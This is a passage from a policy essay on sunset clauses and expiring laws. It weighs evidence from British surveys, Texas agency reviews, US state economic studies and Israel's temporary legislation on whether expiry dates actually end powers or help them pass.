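Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, found larger shifts in two British surveys, of 2,000 and 1,500 people, about tracking phones to contain the virus in the spring of 2020. The University of Bristol's *UK public supports usage of tracking technology and immunity passports* reports that about 70% accepted a voluntary app and 65% a compulsory scheme with stricter enforcement. Acceptance of both rose above 75% when a sunset clause required the deletion of all data after two weeks, and above 85% when people could also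 opt out. But the researchers asked the same people again after adding the limit, so some may have changed their answers because they felt they should respond to a concession. The clause also limited how long the government could keep data, which is different from ending its power to collect it.

An expiry date can also help a bill pass without changing anyone's opinion of it, an effect that opinion surveys would not detect. Kysar's point that temporary tax breaks have a lower official cost applies to the US tax cuts of 2017. Underhill and Ayres cite a projected ten-year cost of $1.5 trillion with the expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. The lower figure let the bill qualify for a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where no Democrat voted for it. Critics predicted that Congress would extend the expiring individual income tax cuts, and in July 2025 Congress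 made most of them permanent.

### When sunset clauses add powers

If expiry dates help new powers to pass and legislators then routinely renew them, sunset clauses could leave more powers in force than there would be otherwise. That depends on how many powers pass because of the clauses and how many later lapse.

Suppose a legislature passes twelve temporary powers. Ten would have passed as permanent laws anyway, and two passed only because they had an expiry date. Without sunset clauses, ten powers would be in force. With them, the number in force after the expiry dates is the number the legislature renews. Sunset clauses therefore add powers when the renewal rate is higher than the share of temporary powers that would have passed anyway, which here is ten in twelve, or 83%.

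These proportions match Fagan and Bilgel's 20% estimate, read as a proportional increase. If expiry dates explained the whole gap between 13% and 5%, only five in every thirteen temporary laws would have passed without one, and any renewal rate above 38% would add powers. The renewal rate above which expiry dates add powers therefore lies between one that almost any scheme would reach and one that requires nearly automatic renewal.

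The extra powers are harder to keep if they expire repeatedly. If legislators renew 95% of powers each time, 86% survive three expiry dates and 81% survive four, so in the example the clauses have reduced the total by the fourth date. The extra powers last if legislators remove the expiry dates, as Congress did with the tax cuts. The example assumes that permanent laws are never repealed, and any repeals would lower the threshold.

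The first Israeli experiment suggests that legislators may not drop the two marginal powers first, even though neither could have passed as a permanent law. Approval of the interrogation policy was 59.2% when it was new and 74.8% when it was already in force, and six months in force raised approval about as much as five years did. Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the status quo, although some people may have assumed that a policy up for extension had worked. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* adds that a law can change social norms while it is in force, which makes people more willing to comply and an extension easier to pass. This would matter for the temporary surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act.

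An expiry date can also change a power's scope, which a count of powers can miss. Sponsors who need a few more votes can offer an expiry date or limits such as exemptions and outside approval. If the expiry date replaces the limits, a broad temporary power passes instead of a narrow permanent one. For example, communities might grant the protector a permanent power to inspect their computers only if it had to show grounds for suspicion first, but accept unrestricted inspection for five years. If they then renewed that power routinely, they would have lost the safeguard because of the sunset clause.

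The most direct evidence would come from powers that a legislature rejected as permanent and then passed with an expiry date. If legislators renewed these as often as other expiring powers, sunset clauses would have added powers that the legislature had refused to grant permanently. Voting records could sometimes show which members changed sides when the expiry date was added, and how they voted at renewal. If most of them voted to renew without new evidence that the power worked, the chance to reconsider it made little difference.

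Rules that put expiry dates on a whole class of laws would help with the selection problem, because sponsors would no longer choose which laws get them. Researchers could, for example, study Britain's 2011 plan to put sunset clauses on new regulations, comparing the number of regulations made before and after the change and the number still in force ten years later. They would have to separate the plan's effect from that of the government's other efforts to cut regulation at the time.

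## Fifty years of agency reviews in American states

State sunset laws set expiry dates for whole groups of agencies, so their record depends less on which bills sponsors chose to make temporary. Colorado passed its law in 1976 and Texas followed in 1977. McMurtry notes that observers generally count the Texas law among the more successful.

### One review in Texas

The Texas Department of Insurance will end on 1 September 2029 unless the legislature renews it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes what happens before then. The commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It had about 30 staff when Mulverhill (2017) wrote *The Texas Sunset Review Process*.

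1. By September 2027, the department sends the commission an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff study the department and publish a report before 2029 begins. They ask whether Texas still needs the department and whether a less restrictive method would protect the public as well. Until the report appears, anyone can comment to them in confidence.
3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the department responds to the report. At a second meeting, the commissioners vote on what to recommend.
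4. The recommendations go into a bill, which passes through both houses like any other between January and June 2029. Legislators can drop recommendations or add their own. The bill can renew the department for up to 12 years.
5. If no bill passes, the department has until 1 September 2030 to close.

The department would keep its full powers during that last year. Its rules would then expire, but the governor could assign any laws still in force to another agency. This prevents a licence requirement from outlasting the only board that can issue licences. The Texas act also contains a savings clause, which keeps an agency's past decisions in force after its authority ends. Penalties already incurred, cases already begun and bonds already issued would survive.

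### Bills that must pass

The closing year gives legislators time to repair an accidental lapse. In 2009 the sunset bill for the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and the legislature held a short special session to keep the department open. In 2017 legislators failed to renew the Texas Medical Board and four boards that license mental health professionals, so the governor called a special session and put the expiring boards at the top of the agenda.

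The original failure had not settled whether Texas needed any of the medical or mental health boards. The medical board survived, but the commission reviewed it again in 2019, ten years sooner than a full renewal would have required, so the 2017 rescue looks like a stopgap. In 2019 the legislature also merged the four mental health boards into one council, after sunset staff found backlogs in licence applications and complaints.

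Bills that legislators feel they must pass also attract people who want to add other provisions. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favors smaller government, complains that special interests have used the sunset process to increase the size and scope of government. It wants to end the "must pass" rule and send policy changes through the ordinary committees. The complaint fits Romer and Rosenthal's warning that a harsh fall-back can help whoever controls the proposal, but the foundation doesn't count the provisions that lobbyists have won. As a modest safeguard, the Texas act requires staff to tell the commissioners about any amendment that changes the commission's recommendations.

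Lobbying can also protect existing rules. The commission's staff received about 2,500 public comments when they proposed ending or transferring several health-related licensing programs in 2014 and 2015.

The same pressure helps the commission. Legislators have enacted about 80% of its statutory recommendations since 2001, while, according to its deputy director, closer to 20% of all bills pass. The comparison favors the commission, because legislators hold ten of its twelve seats and attach its recommendations to bills that agencies need in order to survive.

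### What Texas ended and what it saved

Since 1977 the commission has carried out 603 reviews. Texas has abolished 42 bodies outright (7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 (9%) but moved or merged their functions, though the 603 include repeat reviews and reviews of bodies that the sunset process cannot abolish.

The distinction between abolished and consolidated agencies is not firm. McMurtry reports that in 2001 the commission counted 44 agencies abolished and 11 consolidated. By 2017, according to Mulverhill, the figures were 38 and 46. The number abolished outright should not fall, so the commission probably reclassified some cases after 2001. Its count is therefore only a rough guide to how many powers ended along with the agencies that held them.

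The commission also estimates that its work has saved $1.1 billion in state and federal money since 1985. The estimate draws on fiscal notes, which are official forecasts of what a bill will cost or save, so the amount Texas actually saved may differ.

The commission's savings estimates can depend heavily on one forecast. For 2025 it reported net savings of $135 million over five years, about an eighth of its total since 1985. Almost all of that came from requiring the prison department to place inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner, which staff expected to save over $147 million. If the department is slow to do so, most of the saving will disappear. Changing how a large department works can save far more than closing small boards. The commission's *Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017) proposed abolishing or merging five boards or agencies, yet it estimated that all of its recommendations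 together would benefit the state by only $2.9 million over five years.

The estimated return has also fallen. In 2001 the commission claimed a return of $42.50 for each dollar spent on it since 1982, and a total of $719.9 million. In 2025 it claimed $17 for each dollar since 1985. The starting years differ, but the early reviews seem to have found the largest savings.

Texas has also narrowed agencies' powers without abolishing the agencies. In sessions before 2025, the legislature used sunset bills to remove 68 types of licence, registration and permit, which over 100,000 businesses and individuals held. They covered low-risk work such as training guard dogs and brokering cemetery plots. A review of the Alcoholic Beverage Commission cut its licence and permit types from 75 to 36 and let small brewpubs sell takeaway beer, but it also strengthened the agency's ability to regulate the industry.

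### Eleven states, 505 reviews

Baugus and Bose counted outcomes in eleven states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Those states eliminated 104 of the 505 boards and laws they reviewed, or 21%.

| State | Reviews | Eliminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Eight other states | 105 | 8 | 8% |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |
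| All except Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |

Ohio reviews far more small boards and temporary committees than the other states, which raises the average elimination rate. Without Ohio the rate is about 11%, and without Ohio and Texas it is 7%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in 48 reviews.

Most of the bodies that ended seem to have been minor. Baugus and Bose's examples include the Texas Coastal Coordination Council and the Nevada Commission on Sports. They also looked more closely at 15 reviews, which they did not choose at random. Seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without them, two in abolition and one in a delay.

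Their main evidence that important bodies can end is the Texas dental board, which legislators let expire after it failed to reach a compromise with another board. That example is weaker than it looks because Texas has a dental board again, which the commission reviewed in 2017 and will next review in 2033.

### Why some states gave up

*Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) reports the main findings of an earlier national survey, which Richard Kearney published in 1990. States had ended 325 bodies under sunset laws by January 1989. Common Cause had counted 271 by 1982, so the pace dropped sharply after the first six years, unless the two surveys counted differently. Florida had ended 90 agencies since 1978 but created 104 new ones.

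Some of the twelve states that had given up their sunset laws by 1990 had already closed many state bodies. Illinois had ended 50, Arkansas 28, Rhode Island 17, New Hampshire 15 and Montana 5, which was more than a third of the national total. Disappointment at the number of closures therefore can't explain every repeal. These states may have dealt with the easiest cases and found less reason to keep paying for reviews.

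Kearney found that, apart from Illinois, the states that gave up sunset reviews had legislatures with little capacity to do them. Part-time legislators with few professional staff struggled to finish the reviews. Earlier research by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had found that legislatures with little professional support were also more likely to adopt sunset laws.

According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), South Carolina's auditors completed 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended 15 terminations, but the legislature ended only two minor agencies. It repealed the sunset law in 1998 after concluding that the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. The South Carolina Legislative Audit Council, which carried out the reviews, reported that a 1994 amendment had already removed the timetable for ending particular boards.

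In 1992, another state stopped its agencies from expiring automatically every six years, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, which draws on a 2023 survey. The state's legislature must now pass a bill to end an agency, which puts the burden back on the agency's opponents.

McMurtry cites a 2001 survey in which 16 states said their sunset process had ended or become inactive. Eight of them had replaced it with another form of legislative oversight. Even the Texas legislature nearly abolished its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1993.

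### How many bodies would survive ten reviews?

An 11% rate adds up if it applies at every review. After one review 89% of bodies remain, after two 79%, and after ten 31% (0.89^10). At the usual Texas interval of 12 years, ten reviews would take 120 years.

Bodies that survive the first few reviews probably do better than that, because the 11% is an average across weak and strong bodies. Suppose 20 of 100 bodies are weak and have a 50% chance of ending at each review, while the other 80 have a 1.25% chance. The first review ends ten weak bodies and one strong one, for a rate of 11%. The second ends about six of the remaining 89, or 7%, and later rates keep falling towards 1.25%. After ten reviews, about 71 bodies remain instead of 31.

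The slowdown in Kearney's figures fits this pattern, but it doesn't show whether the surviving agencies deserved to be kept. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that gains from agency reviews faded because early reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and agencies then learned how to get through a review. *Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and more support from the people they serve can easily resist change. If so, some agencies may have been renewed because of that influence and support.

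The calculation also matters for powers that should never lapse. If the protector's floor had a 2% chance of lapsing at each review, the chance of at least one lapse over ten reviews would be about 18%.

### The Texas Lottery Commission

In the best-known recent abolition in Texas, the state ended the Texas Lottery Commission but kept most of its work. The agency had come through a sunset review in 2013, and sunset staff began another after it submitted its self-evaluation in 2023. They found that it was often passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The Sunset Advisory Commission then ordered a second study of the agency's leadership and of couriers, companies that buy lottery tickets for customers who order online.

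Two jackpots did much to discredit the Texas Lottery Commission. In April 2023 one group printed 99% of the 25.8 million possible ticket combinations and won $95 million. In February 2025 a woman won $83.5 million with a ticket bought through a courier. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025), Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick made a ban on couriers one of his top priorities. The governor ordered an investigation, a lottery commissioner and the executive director resigned, and the House removed the lottery's funding from its proposed budget.

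The two bills that would have renewed the commission did not pass. A senator instead introduced Senate Bill 3070, nearly two months after the filing deadline. An analysis published by the Texas Legislature described the commission as "beyond reform". The bill closed the commission and moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. It also banned online ticket sales and limited the number of tickets per transaction.

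The Texas Tribune reported that the ban was almost identical to one in another bill that Patrick favored. By then, the lottery could probably continue only through Senate Bill 3070, so the lottery's supporters had good reason to accept the restrictions. The House voted 71 to 58 against an amendment to end the lottery, then passed the bill 110 to 29.

As with Maryland's electrologists, the body ended but its power survived, here in a narrower form. According to the official forecast published by the Texas Legislature, the move would neither cost nor save the state money, since the commission's funds would move with the game. The expiry date mattered because the commission would have closed if legislators had done nothing, but the scandals mattered at least as much, since the commission had survived its previous expiry date when there were no such scandals.

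The bill also ordered a limited-scope review, in which reviewers may examine only the questions named in the law. The Austin Chronicle reported that they will examine whether the licensing department has the means to protect the lottery's integrity, and whether it is still the right agency to run the game. Such a review normally leaves everything else in force, but in this case the whole lottery will end on 1 September 2029 unless legislators renew it. The Senate had first passed a 2027 deadline.

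The Texas Juvenile Justice Department will have a limited-scope review for the 2027 session but won't face a full sunset review until 2031. A Senate committee's version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1545* (2025) confined the staff's study to the department's duty to favor local programs over secure state facilities for young people. It also barred staff from reviewing the department's independent ombudsman. Staff could therefore scrutinize that one duty without putting the department's existence at risk.

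### Reviews that cannot end a body

Texas regularly reviews some bodies that have no expiry date. They include river authorities, which manage water and related services, and agencies that the state constitution created. The law limits reviews of river authorities to governance, management, operating structure and compliance with the legislature's requirements. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) shows that nine of the twelve bodies in that cycle were not subject to abolition.

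The commission reviewed all nine, whereas British departments often miss the deadlines for reviewing their own regulations. Part of the difference is probably that Texas gives the work to a permanent staff outside the bodies under review. Legislators also passed sunset bills for all four river authorities in the cycle, although none of the authorities would have closed without one. The bills may have been easy to pass because they were not expected to affect the budget.

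A sunset review has less force when the agency has no expiry date, as with the Texas Ethics Commission. Its sunset bill failed in the same session as the lottery commission's, but the lottery commission closed while the Ethics Commission continued under its existing law. The Sunset Advisory Commission could still direct the Ethics Commission to improve how it managed its computer projects and monitored its main contract, because those changes needed no legislation. But the statutory changes did not pass, and the next scheduled review is 12 years away.

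## Statistical comparisons of states with and without sunset laws

Agency records can't show what a state would have done without its sunset law, so economists have compared states with and without such laws. The main danger is confounding, where something else both leads a state to adopt a sunset law and affects the outcome. For example, a legislature that distrusts government may pass a sunset law and cut budgets in the same year, and a simple comparison would make it look as if the law caused the cuts.

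### Spending

*The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) used data on state spending and employment. In a simple comparison that Baugus and Bose quote, states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them. States that reviewed only licensing and regulatory boards spent the most on average, and states whose legislatures chose what to review spent the least. None of these differences was statistically significant.

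Waller tried to isolate the effect of the laws and got a different result from the simple comparison. He concluded that sunset programs reduce state spending while increasing the level of services. The gain was strongest where every agency created by statute came up for review. He attributed it to legislators' oversight of officials, not to closures, which fits the reports of agencies "cleaning shop" before a review. But his result depends on his adjustments, which cannot remove unmeasured differences between states.

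Savings of the size that states report would also be hard to detect in total spending. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated the savings from Texas's reviews at $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009. That is about $29 million a year, in a state with an annual budget of tens of billions. They suggest the averages might also look alike because efficient states had less need for a sunset law and the laws brought less efficient states up to their level. Checking this would require spending figures from before and after each state adopted its law.

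### Regulation

Sobel and Dove's paper *State Regulatory Review* (2012) examines expiry dates on regulations, which need not threaten the agencies that write them. It concludes that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce state regulation. The later version, published in Public Finance Review as *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, has the same main conclusion.

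In their 2012 paper, Sobel and Dove measured regulation in six ways. Four measures covered all 50 states: Forbes magazine's 2010 ranking of regulatory climates, spending per resident on inspection and regulation in 2008, the number of regulatory decisions challenged in state supreme courts between 1995 and 1998, and the number overturned there in the same period. The other two, available for only 28 states, were the number of rules issued in 2007 and the number with a direct economic impact. They then related each measure to 15 features of state procedure, such as cost-benefit analysis, legislative review and sunset provisions.

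States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures. They ranked about nine places better on the Forbes list and spent about $7 less per resident on enforcement. The results held when Sobel and Dove adjusted for unemployment, income, education and the Democratic share of the vote.

Some of the measures are doubtful, however. The Forbes ranking includes a state's bond rating and transport links, which an expiry date on regulations would hardly change. The rule counts are per resident, which makes states with few residents look heavily regulated. New York issued 681 rules and Wyoming 194, but Wyoming issued about ten times as many per resident.

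When Sobel and Dove used totals instead and adjusted for population, sunset provisions were significant on only three of the six measures. One of those three estimates implies that a sunset provision prevents 248 economic rules a year, which is hard to believe because Illinois, the second most populous of the 28 states, issued only 183. The estimate is also larger than the estimated drop in all rules, 169, which should include the economic ones. With 20 explanatory variables and only 28 states, a few unusual states can produce results like these. Stuart Shapiro and Deborah Borie-Holtz, who compiled the rule counts, had found little evidence that review procedures affected how many rules a state issued.

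Sobel and Dove considered whether heavily regulated states might be the ones that adopt strict review, and they rightly say this would make sunset provisions look worse than they are. But the opposite bias is more likely, because where voters and legislators dislike regulation, agencies probably write fewer rules and legislators are more willing to make rules expire. Adjusting for the Democratic vote removes only part of that bias, and data from a single point in time can't show whether regulation fell after states adopted sunset provisions.

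Tennessee does not fit well with Sobel and Dove's conclusion. Its new rules expire after a year unless the legislature extends them, but Sobel and Dove report that legislators have extended nearly all of them, and that only one rule was not extended from 2005 to 2010. If the law reduced regulation there, it must have done so by discouraging agencies from proposing rules, but agencies have little reason to hold back when renewal is almost certain.

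### Gains of 27% and 60%

Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, published in the Journal of Regulatory Economics in 2025, followed states from 1963 to 2021, which avoided the limits of comparing them at a single point in time. They distinguished between agency-based sunsets, as in Texas, rule-based sunsets, as in Tennessee, and executive-led sunsets, in which the executive branch drives the review. Their outcome was gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of what a state's economy produces divided by its population.

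Quandt and Jones's main method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that output per person rises from $30,000 to $40,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $32,000 to $39,000 in a state that doesn't. The first state gained $10,000 and the second $7,000, so the estimated effect of the law is the $3,000 difference. Because states adopted their laws in different years, Quandt and Jones used a staggered version, which makes this comparison separately for each year's adopters and then combines the results.

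They also used synthetic controls, a method described in McClelland and Gault (2017), *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*. For Tennessee, the researcher takes a weighted average of several other states, perhaps half Kentucky, a third Indiana and the rest Georgia, choosing the weights so that the average matches Tennessee's economy before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between Tennessee and this average after the law. Repeating the comparison for states that passed no such law shows how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

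The published estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Gain in GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, headline figure | $14,000, or 59.8% |
| Difference-in-differences, within ten years of adoption | About $9,000, or 27% |
| Synthetic control, Tennessee | About $3,000 |
| Synthetic control, New Hampshire and Utah | Positive but inconclusive |

The 27% figure comes from Quandt's brief for the Archbridge Institute. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives the range for agency-based sunsets as "roughly 27 to 60 percent" over time, so the larger figure probably covers a longer period. The two figures also have different baselines, since a gain of $14,000 is 59.8% of about $23,400 and a gain of $9,000 is 27% of about $33,300.

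A longer period doesn't easily explain the gap. Quandt attributes the gain to early reviews clearing a backlog and finds that it tapers off about five years after adoption, so it should not double later. If the headline figure covers a longer period, part of it probably reflects other changes in the states' economies.

### What else the adopting states had in common

Difference-in-differences works only if the adopting states would have grown in parallel with the others had they not adopted sunset laws. Quandt and Jones use a conditional version of this parallel-trends assumption, which applies only to states that are alike in certain measured characteristics. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because they can't observe how Colorado would have grown without its sunset law. They can check whether the states grew in parallel before adoption, but something else may still have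 affected the adopters' growth at about the same time as the laws.

Alaska, for example, adopted agency reviews at about the time oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977. Unless researchers drop Alaska or adjust for oil, the estimated effect of reviewing licensing boards will include the rise in output from the oil boom. States that suffered badly in the recession of 1973 to 1975 may similarly have passed sunset laws to save money and then recovered quickly. Such a recovery would also fade after a few years.

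McMurtry counts 36 states with sunset laws by 1982, which left only 14 to compare them with. Baugus and Bose count three states that never had one. These are Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota, which are poor comparisons for Texas or Florida. The shortage matters more in later years, as more of the comparison states adopt sunset laws.

Quandt reports that the average effect became "meaningfully smaller" when he and Jones dropped states that were not well matched. He infers that a subset of states accounts for the largest estimates. Some groups of adopters showed small gains or losses. If sunset laws reliably raised output by a quarter, the estimate would not depend so heavily on which states stayed in the sample.

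### Are the gains plausible?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, or about 22% a decade. A state that gained a further 27% over ten years would have grown by about 55%, or 4.5% a year. Since 36 states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1982, most of the country would have boomed. Instead, it had recessions in 1980 and 1981–82, and fairly ordinary growth over the decade as a whole.

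A gain of $9,000 in yearly output per resident would be about 10,000 times as large as Texas's reported yearly savings per resident from sunset reviews. The state reports saving $1.1 billion since 1985, which is roughly $35 per resident in total, or less than $1 a year. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) cites the $1.1 billion in support of sunset provisions.

A gain of $9,000 for each of about 31 million Texans would be around $280 billion a year. A sunset review might raise output without saving the state money, by removing a barrier to work. But the 68 types of licence, registration and permit that Texas removed had over 100,000 holders. If the whole gain came from those removals, they would have to be worth nearly $3 million a year per holder. The gain would have to come from something much larger, such as better management across the whole of state government,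 and nothing in the savings that Texas reports suggests an effect on that scale.

A much bigger policy change than a sunset law had no detectable effect on output. Hayes (2017), in *Effects of Kansas' Tax Reform of 2012*, compared Kansas with a synthetic control after the state cut its taxes. By 2014 and 2015, revenue from the personal income tax was almost 50% below that of the control, but GDP per person had not risen. The study covers only a few years, but Quandt expects the gains from sunset laws to come early too.

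There is also some evidence against the idea that shrinking the body of state law brings large gains. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, used data from 1965 to 2012 to study when additional state legislation contributes to growth. A Princeton senior thesis, *The Effect of New Legislation on State Economies Within the United States* (2026), replicated their work and found that a 10% increase in state provisions raised growth in output per person. Both studies count legislation, not agencies or regulations, so they bear on sunset laws only indirectly.

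Tennessee's $3,000 is a more believable size, but the evidence linking it to the state's sunset law is weak. The Cicero Institute dates the rule-based law to 1991, while Sobel and Dove date it to 1982. If the earlier date is right, the synthetic control matched Tennessee to other states partly on years when the policy was already in force. Quandt and Jones also examined several states and found a robust result only in Tennessee. If three independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

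The Show-Me Institute's *All Caught Up* instead attributes the state's growth to tax policy, and notes that Tennessee had been gradually catching up with neighboring Missouri throughout the 1900s, long before either date.

### Who did the research

Quandt is chief economist and director of research at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for an expiry date on every regulation. The Gray Center, at George Mason University, lists a "Regulatory Sunset Model Bill" among the institute's publications. Jones works for Vulcan Technologies. These affiliations don't make the estimates wrong, and Quandt and Jones have published their data and code, so anyone can check the work.

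The policy advice in Quandt's Archbridge brief deserves more suspicion than the calculations. Quandt acknowledges that the evidence for rule-based sunsets is limited, then recommends that states adopt them alongside agency reviews. He also concludes that sunset laws work best when expiry is a real threat and renewal is "not an automatic habit", yet the legislature in Tennessee, his clearest success, has extended nearly every rule.

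At most, the comparison of state economies shows that some early adopters grew faster than similar states for about five years. Sunset laws may have contributed, but the evidence can't separate their effect from the effects of whatever else those states had in common.

### Output and the scope of powers

Even an accurate estimate of the effect on economic output would not show whether any power became narrower. Texas legislators cut the number of alcohol licence types and strengthened the regulator in the same sunset bill, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using a single figure for the state's economy. Output is almost irrelevant to powers to search homes or intercept messages, since a state's economy can grow quickly while its police gain wider powers.

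This comparison would be impossible if a single protector enforced the floor in every community, because no community would be outside its mandate. The harm from mission creep would also fall mainly on self-government, which GDP doesn't measure.

Researchers could learn more about scope by comparing agencies within one state. Texas sets most review dates years in advance, so they could list each agency's legal powers before and after its review and compare the changes with those at agencies not yet due for review. All the agencies would face the same legislature and economy, which removes most of the confounding from differences between states. Researchers would need to use the originally scheduled dates, because legislators sometimes bring a troubled agency's review forward, as they did with the Texas Medical Board.

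## How often expiring statutes and regulations are renewed

Researchers can also record what happened to individual laws when they were due to expire. Such counts show how often legislators let laws end, though not whether the laws deserved to be kept. One of the few comes from Israel, where the parliament, the Knesset, puts "temporary provision" in the titles of most laws with an expiry date.

### Sixty-eight temporary laws in Israel

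Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov counted the temporary laws passed by Israel's Knesset and examined 68 of them closely in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018). Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit extended the count to June 2018 in *The Finest Hour of Temporary Provisions?* (2019, in Hebrew). The Knesset passed 23 temporary laws in its first ten years and 172 between 2009 and June 2018, and their share of all new laws rose from about 4% to about 13%. These figures are slightly too low because a few laws with expiry dates, such as a ban on human cloning, are not labelled temporary.

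Temporary laws became much more common in Israel in 2020. Kotler Hadari (2020) reported in *The political turmoil*, an article for the Israeli news site Shomrim, that 50 of the 74 laws the Knesset had passed in eight months were temporary. But this was during the pandemic, under a divided government whose ministries used temporary laws to put off their disagreements.

The 68 laws came from different periods, and Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit do not claim that the sample represents all temporary laws. By March 2016, most of the 68 had ended.

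| Outcome or feature | Laws | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Expired by March 2016 | 53 | 78% |
| Still in force in March 2016 | 15 | 22% |
| Extended at least once | 30 | 44% |
| Extended more than once | 20 | 29% |
| Contained a duty to evaluate the law | 9 | 13% |

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that temporary laws may be a useful way to end policies. But the extensions were substantial. The 46 laws with a fixed term or end date had an average first term of one year and eight months, while the 68 laws lasted five years on average.

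The 78% also overstates how many policies the expiry dates ended. Ten of the laws dealt with a single event, such as funding one round of local elections, and would have had no further use. If all ten had expired by 2016, so had 43 of the other 58 (74%). Some temporary laws also ended because the Knesset made their policy permanent. In 2006, for example, a permanent law replaced a temporary scheme that let men volunteer for civilian national service.

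It can even be hard to tell whether a temporary law has ended. The Knesset's database listed 23 of the 68 as still in force, a commercial database listed 18, and the researchers found 15 when they checked each law. Part of the confusion arises because 22 of the laws depended on an event instead of a plain end date. A 1964 law on registering public housing was meant to cover only buildings already finished or under construction, but the Knesset kept updating the cut-off date, and the law was still in force 54 years later.

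Expired laws also stay on the books unless the Knesset repeals them. In 2011 Moshe Gafni, chair of the Knesset's finance committee, objected when the finance ministry wanted to keep an expired law that had cut an allowance for public employees. He argued that a later government could bring back the cut by changing the date. A minister could then tell reporters that he had only extended a deadline and had not voted to cut anyone's pay.

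### Renewals without evidence

The case for expiry dates rests largely on learning what laws do, yet 59 of the 68 laws did not require any evaluation of their effects. Twelve of the 68 were explicitly experiments, and only six of those required an evaluation. Most of the required evaluations were only periodic reports to a committee, and some requirements did not specify what information to collect or who should collect it.

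The national service scheme was one of the experiments. The notes to the 2001 bill promised research, but the law did not require any. In 2004 the government called the scheme a success and asked the Knesset to extend it as a temporary law. A welfare ministry lawyer said the state still had to examine the cost, and a finance ministry official said too many volunteers were dropping out. The committee's chairman accused the finance ministry of inventing a new test after the event, and suspected that the government did not want to commit to paying for the scheme. The committee extended the scheme under protest. If the law had set a test in advance, the Knesset could have judged in 2004 whether the scheme had passed.

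Legislators sometimes get information too late to use it. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members may receive the data on the morning of the debate. Kotler Hadari also describes a measure that let security guards take their work firearms home. The public security minister extended it repeatedly over five years without a Knesset vote, and campaigners against gun violence complained that nobody had collected data on its effects.

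Extensions were easiest when the law let the government make them. Only 11 of the 68 laws set out how an extension should work, and most of these let the government extend the law with the approval of one committee or a single vote of the whole Knesset. The best-known example is the Citizenship and Entry into Israel Law of 2003, which barred most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with an Israeli spouse. The Knesset passed it for one year, during the second Palestinian uprising. By June 2018 the government or the Knesset had amended or extended it 19 times.

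In a 2009 debate on one of these extensions, a Knesset member asked the interior minister how many humanitarian exceptions he had approved in the past year. The minister said he did not remember. Supreme Court judge Edmond Levy cited the exchange as evidence of how poorly the Knesset examined these renewals.

The expiry date also helped keep the law in force despite objections to its content. In 2007, when the law was almost four years old, two members told a committee that they opposed a permanent version but would support a temporary one. One of them called the law a stain on the statute book. The Supreme Court had narrowly upheld it the year before, and the law's temporary nature was a major consideration for the majority. The members and the judges treated the date as a real limit, although the law had already lasted several times its original term.

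The law finally lapsed in July 2021, after a tied vote. Opposition parties that supported it had voted against the extension to defeat a new government. The lapse had little to do with whether the security case for the law still held, and the Knesset passed it again in March 2022.

### Do more bills pass in Israel when they are temporary?

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit also found that, on average, 86.9% of government bills with temporary provisions became law between 1988 and 2018, compared with 67.3% of all government bills. The gap appeared in each of the nine Knessets they studied. As with the American bills that Fagan and Bilgel studied, the gap may reflect which bills the government chose to make temporary. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit claim only a circumstantial link between temporary provisions and passage, citing members who said the expiry date had persuaded them to vote for a bill.

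Even if the expiry date caused the whole gap, about three-quarters of the temporary bills that passed would have passed as permanent ones. Expiry dates would therefore have added laws only if the Knesset kept more than three-quarters of them. In the sample of 68, it had kept 22%. Even allowing for policies that became permanent under another name, this suggests that expiry dates left Israel with fewer laws overall, though not necessarily fewer harsh ones, since the citizenship law survived.

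In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (2019), Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue that governments should not use an expiry date merely to overcome opposition to a bill. They accept a temporary law that suits the problem, such as one that tests an uncertain policy.

### How a federal program outlives its authorization

Expiry can have much less effect in the US Congress than in Israel. An authorization of appropriations is a provision that sets out, for the spending committees, how much money lawmakers intend for a program. It does not provide the money, and it is usually separate from the law that created the program.

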